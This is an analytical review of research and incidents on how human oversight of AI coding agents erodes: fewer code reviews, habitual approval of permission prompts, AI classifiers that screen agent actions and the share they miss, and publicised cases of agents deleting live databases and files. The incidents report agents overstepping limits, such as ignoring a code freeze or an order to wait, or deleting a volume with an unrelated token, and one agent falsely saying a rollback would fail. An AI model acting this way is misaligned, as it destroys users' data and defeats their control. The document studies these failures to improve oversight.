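People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold. Reviews with a written comment grew by a factor of 1.7, slightly more than the number of reviewers (1.5) but much less than the number of pull requests (3.1). If each reviewer had written as many of these reviews as before, the share of pull requests that got one would have fallen from 39% to 19% (39% × 1.5 ÷ 3.1), close to the actual 21%. This fits Naito's capacity model, in which a fixed amount of careful work covers a shrinking share of a growing volume, even if nobody becomes careless.

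Written comments may also have fallen because AI reviewers pointed out problems first and left people with less to add. A reviewer can also read code carefully and approve it without comment, and reviewers approved about half of the company's pull requests without comment both before and after the increase. The fall in written comments is therefore weaker evidence of lost oversight than the rise in pull requests that no person reviewed.

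The company's delays grew and then shrank. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first saved change to merging or closing, and that threshold fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received a written human comment, it rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114, then stayed around 73. A manager who watched only the average delay would have missed that these pull requests were still slower than before. The company had shortened the overall queue by sending fewer changes through careful human review, and late in the period it began approving some automatically after an AI review.

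Reviewers did not review AI-written code more lightly than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision. This suggests that coverage fell because reviewers had too much work, not because they trusted the AI more. But these are averages over hundreds of developers, so some reviewers may still have stopped commenting abruptly.

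### Accepting code is different from finding its errors

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code to 567 human-written ones from the same developers and projects. The people who maintain the projects accepted 83.8% of the AI-assisted pull requests and 91.0% of the human-written ones. They merged similar shares of the accepted pull requests without revision, 54.9% of the AI-assisted ones and 58.5% of the human-written ones.

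The share of pull requests that reviewers accept shows almost nothing about the share of errors they catch. Suppose 16 of 100 pull requests contain errors. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 16 accepts 84%, and so does a reviewer who rejects 16 sound ones and lets every error through. In Watanabe and colleagues' data, maintainers mostly rejected AI-assisted pull requests for reasons other than faulty code, such as their size or an alternative solution. Revisions are somewhat better evidence that people found errors, since nearly half included bug fixes, but the number of bugs fixed doesn't show how many remained.

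Reviewers already missed many bugs before AI agents began writing code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study at Mozilla in which 54% of reviews failed to identify bugs in approved code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that faster merging and higher acceptance of agents' bug fixes did not consistently go with better code after the merge.

Merge rates are just as hard to interpret when the reviewer is an AI. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that 45.20% of agents' pull requests with only AI reviewers were merged (127 of 281), compared with 68.37% of those with only human reviewers (804 of 1,176). The lower rate could mean that AI reviewers kept out more bad code, or that no maintainer was interested in those pull requests, which would leave them with only automatic comments and little chance of being merged.

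Chowdhury and colleagues argue that unhelpful AI comments contributed to the lower rate. In 60% of the 98 pull requests that people closed without merging after only AI review, fewer than 30% of the comments concerned an important problem. But they did not analyse the comments on the 127 that people merged, and those comments may have been equally unhelpful.

### Why studies of the same records disagree

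The study by Chowdhury and colleagues uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection and reports no recorded review for 61.38% of 33,596 agent pull requests. Of the 12,975 with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% had only human ones and 31% had both. The paper's text gives the last figure as 40.34%, but the underlying count is 4,034, which is 31% of 12,975. Only 16% of all the agents' pull requests therefore had a recorded human review.

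Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though a maintainer may have read the code and approved it without commenting. This method can greatly understate human review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review coverage was 68% after the surge, but counting only written comments would put it at 21%.

The low average also depends on which projects and agents it includes. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly reviewed 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. In the remaining projects, the published counts imply a rate of about 10% for agents' pull requests. Codex accounts for about two-thirds of the agent pull requests in the collection. Kraishan found review records for 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2% of GitHub Copilot's, so the average mostly reflects how people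 used Codex.

Chowdhury and colleagues studied a very different part of the collection, the 3,109 pull requests with comments attached to particular lines of code, so every one had a review by definition. Such comments are unusual. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a comparison of agent and human pull requests in which the median for both groups was zero.

The AIDev records in these studies end in mid-2025, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) follows public projects into early 2026 using another collection. The share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. Review coverage therefore rose in public projects while it fell at the company with the productivity target. This may be because volunteer maintainers can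 turn work away more easily than employees whose managers count merged pull requests.

Researchers also have to decide who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent pull requests in Agarwal and colleagues' data, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. She should count as a reviewer when measuring coverage, because a person did look at the AI's output. But she may overlook a mistake in her own instructions that a colleague would notice.

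### Do reviewers become more lenient with experience?

Even if people review every pull request, they may check less carefully as they get used to an agent. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in AIDev. They sorted 11,429 reviews into ten groups, from each reviewer's earliest to latest, and calculated how many ended in approval:

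| Stage of experience | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 28% | 27% | 30% | 28% | 33% | 36% | 33% | 34% | 39% | 42% |

The increase looks gradual, with no step larger than about five points. But it is an average over many reviewers, some of whom could have changed suddenly at different times. Only 52% became more approving, and 28% became less so.

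Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between the first and last groups. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' early work to 13.5 hours in their later work, perhaps because queues were longer. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

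Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. Better code would produce the same pattern, though, because reviewers who find fewer faults would approve more and comment less. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), confirmed the rise in approvals but did not find the expected shift towards comments that took less effort to write.

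Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they demand more evidence before approving it. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Approval rates could still rise if agents are meeting the higher standard, but reviewers may also be less strict on a busy day than they say they are in a survey.

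### Errors that got past review

Errors found after merging are more direct evidence of what reviewers missed. Farrag cites research that predates coding agents and linked low review coverage to more defects after release. Several 2026 studies look for similar evidence in AI-written code.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched popular projects for pull requests that fixed a specific fault in an earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.7% of merged agent pull requests had received such a fix, compared with 2.3% of human-written ones. In projects with both kinds, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). About 70% of the fixes to agent pull requests came from the agent that wrote the original, but the records don't show whether the agent found the error itself or a person pointed it out.

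By contrast, Kraishan found that 6.1% of Codex's pull requests were followed within 90 days of merging by a change labelled as a reversal, compared with 11.5% of human-written ones and 14.5% of those from Devin, another coding agent. Codex had the lowest reversal rate of the five agents, yet Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that it had the highest rate of follow-up fixes. One reason for the difference may be that Kraishan counted any reversal that touched the pull request's most-changed file, even if it undid someone else's work. Files that many people edit would then have high reversal rates however well reviewers had checked the original change.

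Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, come closest to linking later problems to review coverage. They followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for 13 months, until someone changed or deleted them. AI-written lines were about as likely to be changed as human-written ones, but they were corrected, for example to fix bugs, at a 46% higher rate. Corrections also tended to increase the month after AI wrote a larger share of a project's code.

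In Xia and Miller's model, each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of code a project merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of its AI-written code. By that estimate, a project that skips 70% of reviews would need about 34% more maintenance than one that skips 20% (1.06⁵ = 1.34). The model assumes that the increase is steady, so it would not reveal a threshold. Projects that skip reviews may also test their code less, and maintenance includes changes made for reasons other than errors.

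At the company that tripled its output, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly. Research by He and colleagues also found no increase in follow-up bug fixes after AI-written changes. These findings are evidence against a sudden fall in code quality, but oversight can decline even if quality does not. If the AI makes fewer errors but reviewers catch a smaller share of them, the same number can get through as before. AI reviewers could also hide a decline in human oversight by catching errors that people used to catch. If the share of changes with a missed error stays the same while volume triples, three times as many of those changes get through.

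None of these studies plots the errors that reviewers missed against their workload. A company could begin to do so by choosing 100 silently approved pull requests at random each month and asking a second person to read them slowly. At 200 lines an hour, this would take about 30 hours if each pull request were 61 lines long, the median at He and colleagues' company in April 2026. The second reader would miss some errors too, so the company should plant a few errors in the sample to estimate how many. After a year, it could compare busy months with quiet ones to see whether missed errors rise steadily with workload or jump once the queue gets too long.

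## How do users move from approving each action to approving none?

A coding agent on a developer's computer edits files and runs commands as it works, so some of its errors take effect long before code review. Many agents therefore ask the user's permission before acting. For example, an engineer using an agent to merge duplicate customer records can approve each command it sends to the database, or turn on auto-approve and let it run without asking.

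Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the most detailed figures on this choice. It covers millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. In the table, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and a tool call is a single action, such as running a command.

| Measure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
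|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 67% (complex tasks) | 87% (simplest tasks) |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |

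Anthropic describes the growth of auto-approve as gradual and suggests that trust accumulates steadily. In its interpretation, experienced users stop approving actions in advance but monitor the agent and step in when something goes wrong. If so, oversight capacity might fall very little, because people would catch errors during the work instead of before it.

### Does an interruption mean that someone caught an error?

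Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied a correction or missing technical context. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Many interruptions were therefore not responses to errors, and the study did not count the errors that users didn't interrupt.

Users could interrupt more often as they gain experience yet intervene less overall. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, and Anthropic appears to count refusals separately from interruptions. Suppose a new user refuses 7% of requests, and each turn includes three. If her refusals are independent, she refuses at least one request in about 20% of turns (1 − 0.93³), while experienced users interrupt 9% of turns. Experienced users may also take on longer jobs. If their turns last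 twice as long as new users' turns, interrupting 9% of them produces slightly fewer interruptions per minute than the new users' rate of 5%.

Newer records suggest that people make most of their corrections after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they responded with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. This fits the earlier interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers rarely watched an agent at work and put more effort into reviewing the result. Such reviews come too late for irreversible actions, although Anthropic estimates that these make up only 0.8% of tool calls by its business customers' agents.

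The figures for human involvement also come from those customers' agents, and compare easy tasks with hard ones rather than the same task at two levels of delegation. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude did the classifying and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

The longest turns grew smoothly until mid-January and then shortened somewhat. Anthropic argues that they would have jumped with each new model if their length depended only on what the models could do. But the curve is a seven-day average across a fast-growing group of users. It also covers only the longest one in a thousand turns, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Turn length also doesn't show whether anyone was watching.

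### A gradual average of individual switches

For one user in one session, full auto-approve is either on or off. If the share of sessions using it rises from 20% to 40%, everyone may be using it a little more often, or another fifth of users may have switched to it permanently. The average can rise smoothly in both cases, because users who switch permanently can do so on different days.

Anthropic further smooths the curve by estimating each point from neighbouring data, which removes noise but also turns a sudden step into a slope. The users at each end of the curve may also differ. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start.

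Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands that control a computer). Many users therefore seem to try a permissive setting without using it for everything.

Standing rules could make the change more gradual if each covered one more harmless command, but many were much broader. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. Even if these are percentages of rule writers rather than all users, about a quarter of active command-line users had let the agent run almost anything.

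The choice also depends on the job. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. People set limits in advance, watched the agent or reviewed its work afterwards, depending on factors such as trust, time pressure and the consequences of a mistake. The same person could therefore approve every action on a live database and, later that day, none on a prototype.

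Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, not a settled preference. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people who used AI agents said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss the prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Growing use of auto-approve may therefore come partly from irritation rather than trust. To find out how individuals change, Anthropic could follow the same users over time and publish how many auto-approve none, some or all of their sessions at each stage.

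### Why a 93% approval rate proves little

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the company's figure was 97%. Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) reports a 97.1% approval rate for one week's use of Amazon's coding agent, Kiro.

Like acceptance rates for pull requests, these rates show little about what people catch unless we know how many requests were bad. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that agents made fewer bad requests, or that different people were answering the prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual actions. This difference gives the suspicion some support, but it could also arise because a plan gives people more to disagree with.

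An experiment with a known share of unsafe requests is more informative. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained the full invoices. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones.

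If these participants worked with an agent that made only one unsafe request in 100, they would approve about 91% of all requests while still catching 45% of the unsafe ones. If they then stopped catching any, their overall approval rate would rise by less than half a percentage point. A company that tracks only approvals could fail to notice that its users no longer catch unsafe requests.

Participants approved so many unsafe requests partly because the conventional prompt left out information they needed. Other participants saw the exact details of the action and approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%, but took a median of 39 seconds per decision instead of 16. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, of which 31 involved uninformative prompts and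 80 involved users who had turned on auto-approve.

### What happens after fifty prompts

Anthropic tested the effect of repeated approvals by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

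This is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous actions while appearing to check everything. The low detection rate fits the earlier finding that people miss more errors when errors are rare.

The evidence for a decline within a session is weaker. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start. Two figures also can't show whether a decline is gradual or sudden. The testers weren't risking their own files, and Anthropic used the results to justify a product change, so an independent replication would be valuable.

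If the figures do describe one person's decline, turning on auto-approve can remove less oversight than it appears to. Suppose the engineer stops 17 of every 100 dangerous commands at first and 5 after fifty prompts, and then turns on auto-approve. The share of actions she reviews before they run drops from 100% to zero at once, but she stops only 5 fewer dangerous commands per 100, because she had already stopped catching the other 12 while still reviewing every action. A careful colleague who still stops 60 would stop 60 fewer. The amount of oversight lost therefore depends on how many dangerous commands the user was still stopping before the switch.

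Showing people fewer prompts may not make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

| Arrangement | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
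|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model approved eight actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person first wrote rules for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules helped least because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action individually. Perhaps writing the rules had already made them feel protected.

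Eighteen actions are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a full working day. Some approvals may also have been sensible. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed the public post.

### When another AI answers the prompts

Software companies increasingly have a second AI model review an agent's actions in the user's place. In Claude Code's auto mode, this second model allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. If its actions are blocked repeatedly, Claude Code asks the user to decide.

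In March, Anthropic reported that this check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed. Anthropic called the check a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully.

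The automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers, who were not careful reviewers. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands the testers saw, or 89%. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it would have missed the other 11%. The testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. A tired reviewer adds almost nothing to such a check, though a careful one might add much more.

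Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

Other companies have published more about interruptions than about missed dangers. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the check in the coding tool Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of their agents' actions blocked, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 7% because it counts actions rather than chats. None of these figures measures safety, since a check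 that allowed every action would never interrupt anyone.

Kiro's agent used to ask permission before 15.8% of tool calls. In a trial among Amazon staff, the new check reviewed about 30% of actions and passed about 2% of those to the user, or about 0.6% of all actions. The two samples differ, but users clearly see far fewer actions before they happen.

### Defaults and fixed stops

Until August 2026, Claude Code users who wanted fewer prompts had to change a cautious default themselves, which probably helped make the average decline in approvals look gradual. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, except for users who had chosen another default. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions. A company can therefore remove most human approvals for many users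 at once, even if none of them trusts the agent more than before.

Organisations can also prevent users from drifting towards approving nothing by setting fixed points at which an agent must stop for a person. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. In interviews, builders said they deliberately limited their agents to keep them reliable.

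The 60 survey answers behind these figures came largely through the researchers' professional networks, and they date from 2025, so agents may run for longer now. They show that many organisations had settled between approving everything and approving nothing. But the survey didn't measure how carefully people checked at each stop, and someone at the fiftieth stop of the day may be no more attentive than Anthropic's testers were.

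## What do agent incidents show about errors nobody stopped in time?

Approval records show what people let an agent do, but seldom what happened next. Public accounts of accidents show some of what followed. In each case below, an agent reportedly did damage by making an ordinary mistake during routine work, often by treating a real system as a disposable one. AI companies also disclosed in 2026 that agents had got out of test environments, but those incidents have more to do with containing agents than with checking delegated work.

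A mistake can get through because nobody checks the work, because someone checks and misses it, or because someone notices it too late to correct it. These failures correspond to the three factors of oversight capacity: coverage, detection and correction in time.

### Nobody looked

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using an AI agent from the software company Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a reposted account of the case, he told the agent to "freeze" the code after nine days of working with it. He later returned to find the database erased. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still delete live data without his approval.

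The agent's second mistake was to tell Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway (Fortune, 2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started again, he would have permanently lost data that could be recovered.

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a similar incident on 4 November 2026. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law were gone.

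The most disputed case is an outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". One service used by customers was down for 13 hours. The engineers normally required a second person's approval, but had not done so this time.

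Amazon blames a misconfigured access role, and argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Both accounts describe access that was too broad, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Whether to call this human error or AI error therefore matters less for oversight than for blame. Neither account gives the length of the deletion, so it is unclear whether an engineer watching it would have had time to stop it.

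### Someone looked and missed it

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev, gives the most detailed timeline. At about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026, Grigorev started using Claude Code to deploy changes to a website on AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and uses a state file to track which ones exist. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began building everything from scratch.

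He saw a long list of new resources, asked why there were so many, and cancelled the run. The agent had already created some duplicates, so he told it to delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice when the agent replaced the current state file with the old one. Terraform's record now included his live course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

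The agent said it would run "terraform destroy" because deleting the duplicates that way would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this logical and let it continue. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the database, the network and the rest of the platform. He found out when he checked the site and it was down.

Grigorev had caught one error, because a list was plainly too long, but missed another within about an hour. The reason given for using a particular command was sensible, and nothing in it showed that Terraform was working from the wrong file. People in the web-agent experiments made a similar mistake when they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Grigorev had also rejected the agent's good advice to keep the new site separate from the course platform, combining them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

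A case from July 2026 suggests that reading every command would not always help. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about an agent that ran a command for comparing two versions of a database's structure. The command first empties a scratch database, but the agent gave it the address of the live one, so it reset all 22 tables. The developer had let the agent run commands without asking, but a permission prompt would have shown him what looked like a harmless comparison. He learned of the damage from the agent, which this time reported it accurately.

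### Someone saw it too late

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. In her account, which Willison reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and the compressed version left out her instruction. The agent then went from suggesting changes to making them, though nobody had decided that it should.

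At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what the agent was doing. She told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept deleting. She ran to the computer and, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, could stop the agent only by killing every process on the machine. She was watching and recognised the error within about a minute, but she had no working way to stop the agent from her phone. She had no warning from her cautious trial because the failure depended on the size of the inbox.

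PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, had almost no time to react to a coding agent's mistake on Friday 24 April 2026, as its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database.

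Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but even a person watching the agent would have struggled to read the command, realise that the volume was live and intervene in nine seconds. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, although TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* traces the story to a Reddit post that its author has since removed.

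In several of these cases, people relied on written instructions to restrain the agent. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, Yue had asked the agent to wait, and PocketOS had project rules against destructive commands. The agents still had the access they needed to act, so people had delegated more than they thought. A company that uses its agents' instructions to judge how much it has delegated will therefore misjudge some of them.

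Vague instructions cause similar trouble. In one entry adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, an agent attempted migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live database. The published entries don't include times or who noticed the errors, so we can't tell which of the three failures each incident involved.

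### The same error in a draft and in a live system

Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the same deletion took effect immediately when sent through the programming interface, which the agent used. If the agent's request had gone through the 48-hour process, Crane's message ten minutes later would have been early enough.

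A simple model shows how much this delay is worth. Suppose a person takes *m* minutes on average to notice an error and stop it, and is equally likely to do so in any minute until then. If the harm becomes final after *W* minutes, the share of these errors that she corrects in time is

1 − e^(−*W*/*m*)

| Time until the harm is final | Share corrected if stopping takes 5 minutes on average | Share corrected if it takes 30 days on average |
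|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 3% | Almost none |
| 103 seconds | 29% | Almost none |
| 10 minutes | 86% | Almost none |
| 48 hours | Almost all | 6% |
| 90 days | Almost all | 95% |

The share changes smoothly with *W*, but delegation can shorten *W* abruptly. A mistake that could sit harmlessly in a draft for days can become final in seconds when an agent with live access makes it.

Suppose the engineer merging duplicate customer records looks at every merge. When she reviews the merges as drafts, she spots 60% of the wrong ones and corrects 95% of those before release, so 43 of every 100 wrong merges do harm. When the agent executes the merges itself, her detection rate falls only to 57%, but she needs five minutes on average to stop an error and the harm is final after nine seconds, so about 98 of every 100 wrong merges do harm. A 48-hour undo period would bring the figure back to 43, even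 though she would still detect slightly fewer errors than she did in drafts.

The 48-hour undo period helps only if someone notices the error in that time. People notice a missing database within minutes, but if the agent merges a father's record with his son's, the father may not complain for a month.

Repairs also get harder as people keep using the system. The engineer can strike a wrong merge from a draft without affecting anything else, but if the merge is already in a live database, the father and son may both have placed orders since, and someone has to work out whose they were. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. The payment company Stripe was still billing customers who had joined after that backup was made, but their accounts no longer existed in the restored database. Crane expected sorting this out to take weeks.

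### What it took to undo the damage

| Case | Time in which someone could have stopped the agent | What limited or repaired the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Not public | A rollback that the agent had said would not work |
| AWS | Not public | AWS restored the service after 13 hours |
| Grigorev | From the agent's message until the command reached the database | AWS restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours |
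| Yue | At least three minutes, but only at the computer | She killed the agent's processes |
| PocketOS | Nine seconds | Railway recovered the database more than 30 hours later |
| Baude | A lunch break | Dropbox had kept earlier versions of his files |

Lemkin, Grigorev, Crane and Baude all got their data back, but only Baude's recovery looks routine. Grigorev had counted on automatic snapshots, but the command deleted those too. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff then found a snapshot that he couldn't see. Crane believed that his recent backups had been deleted with the volume. Railway later explained that the deletion had made them look unavailable, and that the company also keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. Both men spent hours not knowing whether any of their data had survived.

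Recovery after the harm is done doesn't count towards oversight capacity. The database was later recovered, but on the Saturday after the deletion, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Grigorev responded mainly by delegating less. His agent no longer runs Terraform commands; he reads each plan and carries it out himself. He also set up backups that Terraform doesn't control, and a nightly test that restores one and checks that it works. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface and to the backups themselves. Replit began separating test databases from live ones.

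Of these measures, the delays and separate backups seem more dependable against sudden, obvious losses because they work even when the reviewer is tired. Manual review takes time on every change, and Grigorev had already failed to question one plausible message. Anthropic's auto mode partly follows the same logic. It lets an agent edit files within a project without a further check, since developers can review those edits through version control, but it blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage.

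### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can show how oversight fails, but not how often, because nobody publishes a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data-security products, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. If those cases came from 10,000 runs, one run in 53 went badly wrong, but if they came from a billion, it was about one in five million.

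A rise in incidents would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose agents complete a million runs a month, 1% of the runs contain a serious error, and people stop 90% of those errors. That leaves 1,000 incidents a month. The number would double if oversight declined and people stopped only 80% of the errors, but it would also double if companies ran twice as many agents or if the agents made serious errors twice as often.

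Errors that people stop rarely become public. Grigorev cancelled one faulty run but failed to stop the next. If he had stopped both, he probably would not have published an account of either.

Incidents also receive uneven publicity. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo reported that an agent had deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. Nobody replied. In *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April 2026, 11 days before the PocketOS case. A Railway employee answered that a deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't establish whether an agent was responsible. The similar loss at PocketOS became international news, and Railway recovered Crane's data.

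Even well-known cases can have uncertain causes. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a reality series weeks before its premiere. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a newspaper's sources said an AI agent had deleted it from the production server. TV4's own investigation attributed the loss to "the human factor". *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) adds that a backup had failed and that TV4 postponed the series to 2027. A database of AI incidents could reasonably include or exclude this case.

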